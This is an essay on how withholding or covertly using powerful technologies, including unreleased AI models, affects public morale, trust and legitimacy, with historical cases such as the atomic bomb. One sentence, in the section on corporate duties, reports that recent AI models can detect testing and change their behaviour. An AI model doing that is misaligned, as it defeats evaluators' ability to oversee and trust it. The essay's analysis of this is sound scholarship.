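# Public Morale and Powerful Technologies That Are Withheld or Used Covertly: Evidence and Transparency Norms

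## What morale, withholding and covert use mean here

Governments and companies sometimes withhold a powerful technology from the public, and sometimes use one without telling the people it affects. Artificial intelligence provides a current example of withholding. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

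Such arrangements may affect morale, which here means a population's confidence in its institutions and its willingness to keep contributing to shared efforts, for instance by voting, volunteering or getting vaccinated. This definition covers both feeling and conduct. People who studied morale during the Second World War started with only feeling and took about two years to see that they needed to include conduct.

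### Where the word comes from

Total war made civilian morale a research subject, because governments now depended on factory workers, taxpayers and volunteers as well as soldiers. In February 1942 The Harvard Crimson's *Psychologists Study Morale of Civilians* described a seminar led by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Murray, in which 30 students were preparing worksheets on morale for government fact-finders and private agencies. The same year a society of American psychologists devoted its yearbook, *Civilian morale* (Watson, 1942), to the subject. Watson, its editor, aimed to tell Americans what research had shown so far and conceded that the research was unfinished.

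*Measuring National Morale* (Chapin, 1942), a survey of the field by a Minnesota sociologist, shows how unfinished the work was. Chapin adopted a definition from a study of the Depression, which defined morale as the degree to which a person feels able to cope with the future and reach desired goals, and then described two attempts to measure it.

John Harding built a 20-item questionnaire by comparing two groups. The "high morale" group was 44 eminent social scientists and public figures who gave much of their time to the cause. The "low morale" group included 32 men found loafing on Boston Common during working hours. The items that separated the groups clustered around confidence, tolerance, realism and idealism, and the high group was "by no means an optimistic group". Delbert Miller tested 200 undergraduates and found that morale was most closely related to how far they identified their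 own goals with the nation's. Nobody had tried either scale on a representative sample, so Chapin held that no scientific statement about national morale was yet possible. Chapin thought a full measure would need to cover both opinions and behaviour, such as voting, giving money and making personal sacrifices.

British officials reached the same view more slowly. In *Half the Battle*, a history of wartime morale in Britain, Mackay (2002) describes how the Ministry of Information spent the first two years of the war tracking rumours and complaints. By October 1941, the head of its intelligence division had decided that what people did was the better measure. Mackay's list of indicators includes both attitudes and behaviour. The signs of good morale include calmness, support for leaders, belief in victory, volunteering and low absenteeism, while the signs of poor morale include panic, apathy,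 scapegoating and strikes.

The choice of indicators can change the conclusion about morale. Historians still disagree about British morale in 1940, and Mackay complains that the harshest of them, Clive Ponting, counted crime and idle shipyard workers but left out the surge in volunteering and the purchase of war bonds. Anyone studying whether secrecy damages morale could make the same mistake by choosing indicators after the fact.

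### Trust, legitimacy and the things researchers can count

Trust is narrower than morale. It is people's expectation that an institution will act competently and in their interest when they cannot check. Legitimacy is an institution's right to exercise its power or, in the sociological sense, people's belief that it has that right. The three do not always occur together. A citizen may accept that a government has every right to run a weapons programme and still expect it to run the programme badly. Another may distrust the health ministry and still volunteer at a clinic. Someone who trusts the authorities completely may contribute nothing because they assume no help is needed.

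Nobody can observe morale directly, so researchers use stand-ins. Trust surveys are the cheapest. Anthropic, an AI company, polled 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that they wanted accountability from AI companies, a finding it had little reason to invent. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of the RAND Corporation, asked 2,000 US adults what kinds of organisation they would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI. Service take-up, such as whether people accept a vaccine, see a doctor or report a crime, is closer to a measure of behaviour. Researchers also use political participation and self-censorship, which happens when people stop saying or looking up lawful things because they think someone is watching.

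All of these measures can mislead. People tell pollsters they distrust an institution but keep using it, take-up of a service also depends on its price, and anger can raise or lower election turnout. A fall in several measures at once, among the same people, would be much better evidence of falling morale than a fall in only one.

### Shallow and deep secrets

People can react only to what they know or suspect, so a secret's effect depends on how much of it is visible. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) develops a vocabulary for this from a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for private disputes. Suppose an employee's boss holds a closed meeting about her performance. The secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, and deep if she has no idea it took place. She can ask about a shallow secret, bargain over it or investigate, but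 she can do nothing about a deep one. Scheppele thought that this gave her a stronger complaint when she found out about a deep secret.

For state secrets, Pozen replaces the sharp line with a scale. A secret's depth depends on how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. A CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister becomes a shallower secret if the agency tells a few Justice Department lawyers, even though the public has learned nothing, because their job is to enforce the law and they may object. If the government tells everyone the day after the killing, the secret still counts as deep, because nobody outside had a chance to influence the decision.

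The depth of a secret depends on how it is described, a difficulty Pozen does not claim to solve. Americans in 1943 expected their government to be developing new weapons, but hardly any expected a nuclear one, so the bomb could count as either a shallow secret or a deep one. The same difficulty applies to unreleased AI models. It is by now a shallow secret that companies hold stronger models than they sell, but a particular ability of one of those models might be a deep secret.

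Deep secrets about AI may not last long. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. But participants also said that commercial pressure, insiders leaking milestones, and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

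Applying this vocabulary to companies requires caution because Pozen's argument concerns governments, which act in their citizens' name and with their money. A company owes the public less on that ground, so an equally deep secret may not cause the same grievance. Depth is also not a measure of wrongdoing. Condon, another legal scholar, draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct.

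The table sorts cases by whether outsiders know a capability exists and whether its holder is keeping it from the public or using it.

| | Outsiders know it exists | Outsiders do not know it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Withheld** | Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, April to June 2026 | The atomic bomb, between its first test and its first use in 1945 |
| **Used** | Allied bombers over Germany: the public knew of the raids but not of the next target | US radiation experiments on human subjects in the Second World War |

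A case can change category quickly, as Mythos did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, described Mythos as the company's most capable model to date. According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), Anthropic gave access only to a vetted group of defensive partners because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that on June 9 the company released a public version with added safeguards.

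The rows also overlap. A company that keeps a model from its customers may well use it in its own work, and Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, "covert use" describes only the bottom-right cell, where the people affected do not know about the use. The atomic bomb fits its cell a little awkwardly, because no member of the public wanted one. The case provides evidence about fear and the shock of disclosure, but very little about how people feel when they are denied something they could have used.

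### How morale could fall

Even if an institution has no secret, people who believe it would hide something important discount whatever it tells them, including what is true and reassuring. Chapin thought that wartime censorship worked this way, leaving people unsure of the facts in any given case, though this was a judgement rather than a measured result. Public dissatisfaction that could feed such suspicion already exists for AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, by 73% to 13%, Americans thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of it. But this complaint is about disclosure in general, and people might make it about any industry.

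Betrayal comes later, when a journalist, leaker or court reveals what the institution had hidden. People then learn both what it did and that its earlier assurances were unreliable. The damage can spread to matters unrelated to the secret. It should be worst for deep secrets, because people who already knew that something was being withheld are less surprised. Pozen suggests that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war had they known what weapons it could unleash. Learning such a thing afterward casts doubt on the consent people have already given.

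Resentment, by contrast, depends on people knowing that the capability exists and wanting it. For example, a patient who hears that a drug works may resent being unable to get it. With AI, the grievance may be as much about rank as about access, because some firms received Mythos and others did not. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their full models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, which would make the inequality permanent.

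There is also the loss of purpose or control, which comes closest to the oldest definition of morale, the feeling that one can cope with the future. If the decisive work happens inside a few companies, on systems nobody else can see, people may reasonably wonder what their own effort is for. Chapin observed the reverse in Minneapolis, where organisers gave every volunteer a definite task and believed this kept spirits up.

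Polls show that Americans worry about control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Neither result shows that withholding causes the worry. People who fear AI might feel worse if companies released everything.

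### How secrecy could help, and disclosure hurt

That last possibility deserves as much weight as the four above. People can't feel betrayed by a secret they never discover, and one they partly know about may comfort them if they think someone competent is keeping a dangerous technology secure. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, gives this view some support. Asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage, while 17% chose leaving developers free to innovate and bring its benefits to the public. Respondents preferred required government review before release to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The research group Just Capital found that 78% of Americans who use AI every day would support a pause or slowdown to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Daily users have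 the most to gain from quick releases, so resentment ought to appear among them first.

Disclosure can also frighten people. Readers of Mills, for example, learned that a company holds a model its own staff doubt they can control, and they could do nothing about it. But fear is different from low morale, and Harding's high-morale group was not cheerful. Before the war, British planners expected bombing to cause mass panic, but on the account that Mackay largely defends, people were frightened and carried on. The parallel is loose because bombs are not secrets, but it is a reason to be wary of officials who predict that the public could not bear to know.

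Part of the disagreement is about how to define morale. Early in the war, the British research group Mass-Observation accepted that leaders might hold the public's interest with either "truthful or lying versions of the situation". A year later it counted confidence without a basis in fact as a defect of morale. Under the later definition, secrecy that reassures people by misleading them cannot produce good morale, whatever surveys find. It seems better to leave truth out of the definition and treat confidence based on falsehoods as real but fragile morale. Researchers can then test whether secrecy comforts people, leaving political theory to address whether it is right to comfort them that way.

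### What evidence would tell these apart

The explanations make different predictions, mostly about timing and about who is affected:

- If suspicion is at work, trust is low before any exposure, and lowest among people who believe that something is hidden, whether or not it is.
- Betrayal predicts a sudden drop at the date of exposure, larger for deep secrets than for shallow ones.
- Resentment should be strongest among people who would have used the technology, and it should fade once they can.
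- A loss of purpose or control should not fade on release, and might get worse.
- If withholding reassures people, trust rises when a company announces that it is holding something back and explains why.

The June 2026 release of the public version of Mythos could have helped to separate resentment from loss of control if researchers had surveyed the same people before and after it, and preferably also recorded their behavior.

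An experiment would have to separate the effect of learning that a company is withholding a powerful model from the effect of learning that the model exists, because the model's existence alone may explain any drop in morale. It would need at least three groups: one that reads nothing about the model, one that reads that it is on sale, and one that reads that its maker is withholding it. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of withholding. A fourth group, told that the model is being withheld and why, would show whether an explanation helps.

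Nobody appears to have measured how withheld AI affects morale. Six searches of preprints, news and the wider web, up to December 2026, found no study or poll that does so. The closest polls asked related questions. AIPI asked about reviewing models before release, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to judge whether a model is safe. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI this year after two years of warming, young adults most of all. The timing fits the arrival of withheld models, but the young adults in that survey had also grown more sceptical about what AI would do to jobs, and a trend line can't show which worry came first.

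## What political theory says about power kept secret

Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether rulers may keep secrets from the people they rule. Most of the argument is about normative legitimacy, meaning whether the rulers' power is justified. Several of these philosophers also made claims about trust and public spirit, usually without evidence, and researchers could test some of those claims.

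### Kant's test

In "Perpetual Peace" (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the general rule on which someone acts. Kant reasoned that if a ruler has to hide a rule because everyone would resist it if they knew about it, they must be resisting because it is unjust. One example is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own. The large state can't announce this policy because the small states would unite against it, and Kant took that as a sign that the policy is wrong.

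The test applies to rules rather than single acts, so it allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, where police would find nobody if they announced the date but can openly defend a rule that allows surprise raids. Similarly, a company whose AI model has found flaws in widely used software can't publish them at once without helping attackers, but it can publish its rule for when to disclose them.

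Nobody knows how general the rule should be. If it includes the date, the raid fails the test, but if it is as broad as "use whatever means serve a good end", almost anything passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions why a rule that defeats itself when published must be unjust. It favours a revision by the philosopher David Luban, under which resistance counts against a rule only if it rests at least partly on good moral grounds, which the mafia lacks. That seems right, but someone must first judge those grounds, which is much of what the test was supposed to do.

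Kant's publicity test is also weaker when applied to the powerful. Kant conceded that whoever has decidedly superior power has no need to conceal plans, so a rule that is openly stated may still be unjust. This matters for any technology whose holder is far ahead. A government with an unmatched weapon could announce that it will share the weapon with nobody and lose nothing by saying so. Its policy would pass the test, and the announcement might frighten people more than silence would.

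Kant added a second principle, that rules which need publicity to succeed agree with both politics and right, because they work only by removing distrust. He put off explaining it fully. The principle fits shared efforts such as vaccination campaigns well, because a ministry cannot run a campaign in secret the way it can run a spy ring.

### Bentham and Rawls on public confidence

Jeremy Bentham linked secrecy directly to morale. In "Of Publicity", a chapter of a work on parliamentary procedure from around 1791, he argued that legislatures should open their proceedings to the public, partly to keep members to their duty and partly to secure the people's confidence. "Suspicion always attaches to mystery," he wrote. If Bentham was right, secrecy reduces trust in an institution even before anyone exposes what it is hiding. He allowed exceptions, including when publicity would help an enemy.

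It is less clear whether openness also improves decisions. James Madison thought that secrecy had helped the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, because delegates who had taken positions in public would have felt bound to keep them. Later research, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this some support. Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed more to self-interest in public than in private, and Meade and Stasavage found that publicity made central bank advisers less likely to voice dissent. Publicity could therefore raise confidence in an institution while making its decisions worse.

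John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that the principles behind a just society's main institutions must be public and must not depend on anyone's ignorance. Citizens must know the principles and know that others know them too. The principles must also be clear enough to follow, and people must be able to see whether others generally comply. One of his reasons was that public principles make a society more stable, because people are more likely to support institutions that they themselves see as just.

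G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, answered with a case from wartime Britain. Everyone expected everyone else to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was, and people often couldn't tell whether others were doing it. Cohen was arguing about principles of justice, not state secrets, but his example suggests that a shared effort can survive when people know little about how much each person owes or whether others are contributing. Defenders of Rawls can reply that people need more assurance that others are contributing as their own sacrifice grows relative to the benefit, because they don't want shirkers to exploit them. In Britain the benefit was enormous and few people doubted it. A population that disagrees about whether powerful AI is worth having may need more assurance.

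### Sidgwick's secret morality

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. His main example is lying. An occasional lie may do good, but if everyone accepted that lying is sometimes fine, the general feeling against it would weaken. He thought those who understand the exceptions should keep them secret, along with the doctrine that a secret morality is useful, which "should itself be kept esoteric".

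Sidgwick's argument is about morale, and it has some merit. It treats public honesty as a common good that too much openness about exceptions to it could destroy. An official who hides a danger because the public would panic is reasoning much as Sidgwick did.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into an elite who know the real reasons for the rules and a majority whom the elite manage, so that institutions work only as long as most people misunderstand them. Luban thought this label was too kind, because under Sidgwick's scheme the majority would not even know that there was a secret, and proposed "conspiratorial utilitarianism" instead. He also attacked the assumption that the people in charge know better. Even if few people are wise, nothing about how societies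 pick leaders guarantees that they pick those few.

The argument also has a practical problem. Sidgwick attached conditions to it, such as a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and the policy goes badly wrong if the secret gets out. People then discover both the lie and the theory used to justify it, which makes the betrayal worse.

### Thompson's paradox and the replies

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem its modern form in a 1999 essay, reprinted in a later book as *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 2004). Some policies that citizens would want can work only in secret. In an example from Mokrosinska's *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), police could not infiltrate criminal networks if they revealed in advance where they would place their agents. But citizens can't consent to a policy they know nothing about, and telling them enough to judge it may stop it from working.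 The conflict lies within democracy, so weighing democracy against security doesn't help. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* recounts Thompson's view that some of the best reasons for secrecy are the same ones that support openness.

Thompson proposes that citizens consent to the rules for secrecy instead of to each secret. Thompson and Amy Gutmann developed this into a criterion under which a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and review the details afterwards. The criterion therefore permits shallow secrets and forbids deep ones. The United States fell short of it for a long time. According to Thompson, the criteria for classifying information were themselves secret until recently, and officials were creating more than three and a half million new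 secrets a year.

The answer works well for undercover policing, where everyone knows the practice exists and can argue about its limits, but badly when people don't know that the practice or technology exists. Wartime Americans would probably have approved the secret development of new weapons, but that consent would not have shown whether they accepted an atomic bomb. This is a new form of Kant's problem of how general to make the rule.

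Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, doubts that anyone can enforce such rules. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007), he points out that only someone who has seen a secret can judge how much harm its disclosure would do. The executive makes that judgment, but it is also the body that citizens want to check. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons for a secret can reveal it, so officials may offer only vague ones.

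US governments long refused to publish even the total intelligence budget. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would soon lead to debate about the details. Congress required publication of the total anyway in 2007, and the agencies have still kept most of the details secret. The executive can therefore overestimate the harm of disclosure, and outsiders can sometimes correct it, though in this case that took decades.

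Oversight by legislators and judges also has problems. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants, and US courts have tended to defer to the executive on what disclosure would harm. Better access to information could fix some of this, but Sagar argues that members of a secret committee still couldn't go public alone. The majority would control what comes out, and citizens couldn't tell whether it was protecting them or its own party.

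Bentham proposed publishing secrets after a delay. He argued in his *Constitutional Code* that the harm from publishing a secret ends at some point, while the good that publicity does never ends. But someone has to decide when the harm has ended, and Bentham admitted that defence and foreign relations hardly allow a time limit. Sagar concludes that democracies depend on leaks in practice. If so, they tend to find out about abuses through exposure, which is the way most likely to leave people feeling betrayed.

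Sagar shows that citizens lack the information they would need to be sure they can trust their overseers, but this doesn't mean that oversight is useless. People rarely have such information about surgeons or pilots either. A committee with members from rival parties can make abuse less likely, and a reasonable public should give that some weight.

Another reply doesn't require citizens to consent to particular policies. Mokrosinska's *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) argues that a democratic state's authority depends on who makes its decisions and how, not on their content. Citizens should therefore accept even laws they dislike, and by the same reasoning they may have to accept a decision whose content they don't know. On this view, some secrets are legitimate even without an emergency. But the argument assumes that the state has stayed within its authority, and someone has to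 be able to check that.

### Do companies owe the same justification?

Most of these arguments concern governments, and Mokrosinska explains why they may apply differently to companies. A private group such as a church or a firm can plausibly claim privacy, meaning that some of its affairs are nobody else's business. A government can't claim this against its citizens because it answers to them. A company therefore needs no public mandate to leave a product unreleased. People who wanted the product may be disappointed, but ordinarily the company has taken nothing from them.

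That defence fails once outsiders have a legitimate interest in what a firm does. An AI model that can break into common software endangers people who never dealt with its maker. Some private products also influence court decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants can't choose another product, as a shopper could, and because the owner treats its method as a trade secret, they can't inspect a calculation that contributes to their sentence.

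Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues more broadly that social media, search and AI companies already govern, because they decide what people can say and find. These companies have tried to earn acceptance by copying public institutions, as Meta did when it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions on users' posts. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's rules fairer but can't justify the company's role in making them. This argument concerns sociological legitimacy, which is whether people accept a company's rule. It doesn't settle what companies owe, because people might accept rule that they ought to reject.

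It seems reasonable for a company's duty to explain itself to grow with its power over people who can't easily refuse it. A firm that holds back an ordinary product owes the public almost no explanation. If it holds back something dangerous that might escape or be stolen, it owes the public an explanation of the risk. If it covertly uses a capability on people, it owes them much the same justification as a state would. When a government asks a firm to withhold something, the government has its own duty to explain the request.

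Disclosure won't always be enough to meet these duties. Rost notes that publishing a trade secret can end the secrecy, but that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Outsiders might not learn what they need to know even with full access to such a model.

### Undiscovered secrets

A secret can damage an institution's legitimacy even if nobody ever finds out. The Polish government, for example, refused to confirm or deny that it had hosted secret CIA prisons between 2002 and 2004, saying secrecy was necessary for national security. Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. Mokrosinska argues that such necessity may vindicate a secret without making it legitimate. Many theorists hold that democratic decisions need citizens' authorisation, and citizens can't authorise what the state prevents them from knowing. On that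 view, the secret lacked legitimacy from the start.

The political theorist John Dunn, quoted in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009), writes that the more governments control what citizens can know, the less they can claim those citizens' authority for how they rule. Chinen accepts this danger but doubts that it supports a firm rule, because a ban on secrecy can also leave citizens without the information they need for meaningful consent.

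Unlike illegitimacy, damage to morale depends on people suspecting or discovering the secret. A hidden programme may still hurt people noticeably, such as by starting a war that goes badly, but then they are reacting to the war. An illegitimate secret may therefore leave morale untouched for decades, while a legitimate one may do great harm if it leaks at a bad moment. Researchers can't use opinion surveys to establish whether a secret was legitimate, or arguments about legitimacy to predict how people will react to the news.

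### What a reasonable public would conclude

A simple calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows that trust can rise when no secret is discovered, as well as fall when one is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public thinks there is an 80% chance that an institution with a powerful new capability is well-meaning. It expects a well-meaning institution to hide the capability 30% of the time and an ill-meaning one to hide it 90% of the time. Suppose also that the public always discovers a hidden capability.

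In a group of 100 institutions like this, 80 would be well-meaning. Of those 80, 24 would hide the capability and 56 would announce it. Of the 20 ill-meaning ones, 18 would hide it and 2 would announce it. Only 24 of the 42 that hide it would be well-meaning, so when people discover that an institution hid the capability, their trust should fall from 80% to about 57%. Of the 58 that announce it, 56 would be well-meaning, so an announcement should raise trust to about 97%. Average trust across all 100 would still be 80%.

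If people's expectations are accurate and they reason correctly, news can't lower their trust on average, whatever the exact numbers. If hearing the news would lower their trust, not hearing it would raise it. The news does help people tell well-meaning institutions from ill-meaning ones. On average, trust in the well-meaning ones rises to about 85%, and trust in the ill-meaning ones falls to about 61%. That fall hardly counts as damage, since those institutions didn't deserve the trust they lost.

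Average trust falls if people over-generalise, whether by reading too much into a discovery or by blaming institutions that had no part in it. If discovering that an institution had hidden something cut trust to 40% instead of 57%, average trust would drop to about 73%.

Average trust also falls if institutions hide more than people expected. If 70 of the 100 hid their capability while the public expected 42, average trust would be about 69%. This can't last indefinitely, because people learn that well-meaning institutions often hide things too, and a discovery then lowers their trust less. Under strict norms, a discovery lowers trust more. If people expected well-meaning institutions to hide their capability only 10% of the time, discovering that one had done so would cut trust to about 31%.

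Finally, secrecy can be harmful even when average trust stays at 80%, if losing trust does more harm than gaining it does good. Suppose people will join a vaccination campaign only if they think there is more than a 60% chance that its organiser means well. All 100 institutions could have run one before the news, but only 58 could afterwards. If people required 90% instead, none could have run one before the news and 58 could afterwards. Whether secrecy damages morale therefore depends partly on how much trust a particular effort needs, which researchers would have to measure.

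In the example, an announcement raises trust to 97% because the institution could have kept quiet. If a law forces every institution to announce, and all of them obey, people learn nothing about motives from an announcement and trust stays at 80%. Such a law may still be worth having, because it lets people prepare for what is coming and object to it.

The least realistic assumption is that hidden capabilities are always discovered. In a revised example, 800 of 1,000 institutions are well-meaning. Half of the well-meaning institutions and half of the others have a capability, and those that have one hide it as often as before, but only half of the hidden capabilities are ever discovered. The public now often sees nothing, and can't tell whether an institution has no capability or has kept one hidden.

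| What the public sees | Well-meaning institutions | Ill-meaning institutions | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement | 280 | 10 | 97% |
| Discovered hiding | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Nothing | 460 | 145 | 76% |

The average is still 80%, but silence now lowers trust a little, even in the 500 institutions that have no capability to announce. If nothing hidden ever came to light, silence would lower trust further, to about 73%. Bentham's suspicion can therefore be rational, though it also falls on institutions that are hiding nothing.

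All this assumes that people know hiding is possible. If it never occurs to them, their trust stays at 80% when an institution is silent, and the average across all 1,000 institutions rises to about 82%. Deep secrets can keep trust higher in this way for as long as they last. But only 60 of the 105 institutions that are successfully hiding something are well-meaning, so the public's 80% trust in that group is far too high.

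## Historical cases: atomic secrets, codebreaking and experimental drugs

Historical cases give some idea of how real populations revise their beliefs, which they do less neatly than Bayes' rule requires. The atomic bomb was a withheld technology that almost nobody knew about before August 1945. British codebreakers read German messages for most of the Second World War, but the public didn't learn of it until almost thirty years after the war. American regulators openly withheld experimental AIDS drugs from patients and gave their reasons.

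### The atomic bomb after Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima ended the deep secrecy around atomic weapons, but several shallow secrets remained. Americans now knew that their government had the weapons, but not how many, how fast their power was growing, or how far the Soviet Union had got with its own. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the field under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, so officials had to decide to release it rather than to hide it. Galison (2010), in *Secrecy in Three Acts*, treats the law as a turning point, when American secrecy spread from things like troop positions to an entire field of physical science.

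In April 1952 Truman's Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament to see whether any hope remained of controlling the arms race. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired it. The other four members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, who would soon head the CIA. A memorandum held by the Truman Library (1952) records their doubts about writing a report at all, because it might leak and journalists like the Alsop brothers might then keep prying until they had the rest.

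The State Department's Disarmament Panel delivered its report in January 1953. It expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs before long to destroy American civilisation, however many more the United States built. The panel wanted the public to know that the Soviet Union might be only a few years from having a thousand bombs, and might have five thousand a few years after that, according to a passage the blogger johnw quotes in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*. The panel didn't propose publishing anything about how to make a bomb. It wanted the government to be at least as candid with Congress and its own officials as with the public, which suggests it thought Congress and officials were badly informed too.

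### Oppenheimer's case for candour

Oppenheimer took the argument to the public that July in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953). He could not disclose anything classified, and he was frank about how awkward that was. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, and said he would like to present the evidence but couldn't. He thought the lead would soon be worth little, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviets' two-thousandth.

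His case for candour rests on how democracies make decisions. He argued that American policy draws its strength from debate among many agencies and from a public that is confident it knows the truth, and that secrecy weakens both. Responsible people won't offer an opinion on a subject if they believe somebody else knows facts that they don't.

Officials suffer in the same way. After leaving office, Truman publicly doubted the evidence for the Soviet bomb, although his staff had briefed him on it while he was President. Two former leaders of the wartime bomb project shared his doubts, but they no longer had access to the evidence. A senior air defence officer said that American policy was to protect the bombers that would strike back, not really to protect the country. Oppenheimer thought such follies happen when even the people who know the facts can find no one to discuss them with.

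These examples support Oppenheimer's main claim, that secrecy made well-placed people wrong, but they offer less evidence about morale. His one observation directly about morale doesn't obviously help his case. He reports that every responsible group with whom he had discussed the prospects candidly came away with "a great sense of anxiety and somberness". Gloom alone isn't low morale, and he doesn't say whether these people then worked harder or gave up. He also had a stake in the argument, since he had opposed the crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and a better-informed public might have agreed with him.

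### The fear of telling people

One objection to candour was that it would help the enemy. Oppenheimer replied that anyone prepared to analyse what the press had already published could work out the basic facts, and that the Soviet government surely had. He even thought it safer for the Soviets to know how strong the United States was. He thought some things should stay secret, but not the effects of the weapons, their approximate numbers or the general estimate of where the enemy stood.

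This test applies fairly well to AI. If rival laboratories and foreign governments already know roughly what an unreleased model can do, hiding this from the public protects very little. The test is harder to apply when a description would itself teach rivals something, as it might if they did not expect a method to work at all.

The other objection was that the truth would cause despair, or make Americans too ready to accept a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. Oppenheimer answered from conviction, saying that a country like the United States could not really survive "if we are afraid of our people". The panel had likewise judged that "the present danger is not of hysteria but of complacency", but neither he nor the panel could prove it.

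Still, knowing the facts in private did not keep President Eisenhower from contemplating preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. He never adopted the idea, but the fact that he considered it weakens the case for keeping facts from the public for fear that people would favor preventive war.

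### Operation Candor

Eisenhower liked the panel's proposal. In May 1953 a report to his National Security Council, which advises the President on defence and foreign policy, recommended "an affirmative policy of candor toward the American people". C. D. Jackson, the President's adviser on psychological warfare, began planning a series of national radio and television talks called "The Age of Peril". The project became known as Operation Candor.

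The planners' papers show that informing people was only part of the purpose. In *Candor And Korea*, the historian Ira Chernus quotes James Lambie, who headed the project and told the White House chief of staff that "candidness is a mere tool" and that the operation was largely inspirational. The chief of staff agreed and called it "fiber-toughening for the long pull". Eisenhower wanted people to accept higher taxes for defence and to be vigilant without panicking. Chernus therefore reads Candor as a campaign to manage the public's emotions, at a time when the administration had decided against any serious move on disarmament.

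That seems right about the planners, though a government can tell the truth for selfish reasons. But officials who choose facts for their effect on the listener will leave out the ones that have the wrong effect. Much the same happened to Operation Candor.

*Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* (johnw) reports that President Eisenhower rejected drafts of the speech as so gloomy that they would terrify the country and leave it without hope. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey had already objected to announcing grim facts before the government could say what it would do about them. The campaign's name was also awkward because it implied that the government had been less than candid before.

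In August, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, which made the message more urgent and more frightening. The columnist Stewart Alsop reported the dispute inside the administration in September. Some officials feared that frank talk about Soviet capabilities would undermine public confidence, according to the summary of his column in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Newspaper Article on President Eisenhower’s Proposed “Operation Candor” (1953)*. Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also disagreed with the project but avoided attacking it directly, as Touran (2019) recounts in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, a reader's guide to the commission's official history.

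Eisenhower solved the problem by ending the speech with a hopeful proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union each give some of their nuclear material to an international body for peaceful use. Dulles wanted such a dramatic gesture anyway, because he was worried about keeping the allies together. Eisenhower gave the "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, but the talks to the American public were never broadcast.

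Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations kept some of the candour. He said that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He gave no figure for the stockpile, and American newspapers paid more attention to the hope in the speech than to the warning. Eisenhower did tell people more than they had heard before, though the Eisenhower Library is generous in crediting him with putting the control of nuclear science squarely before the public.

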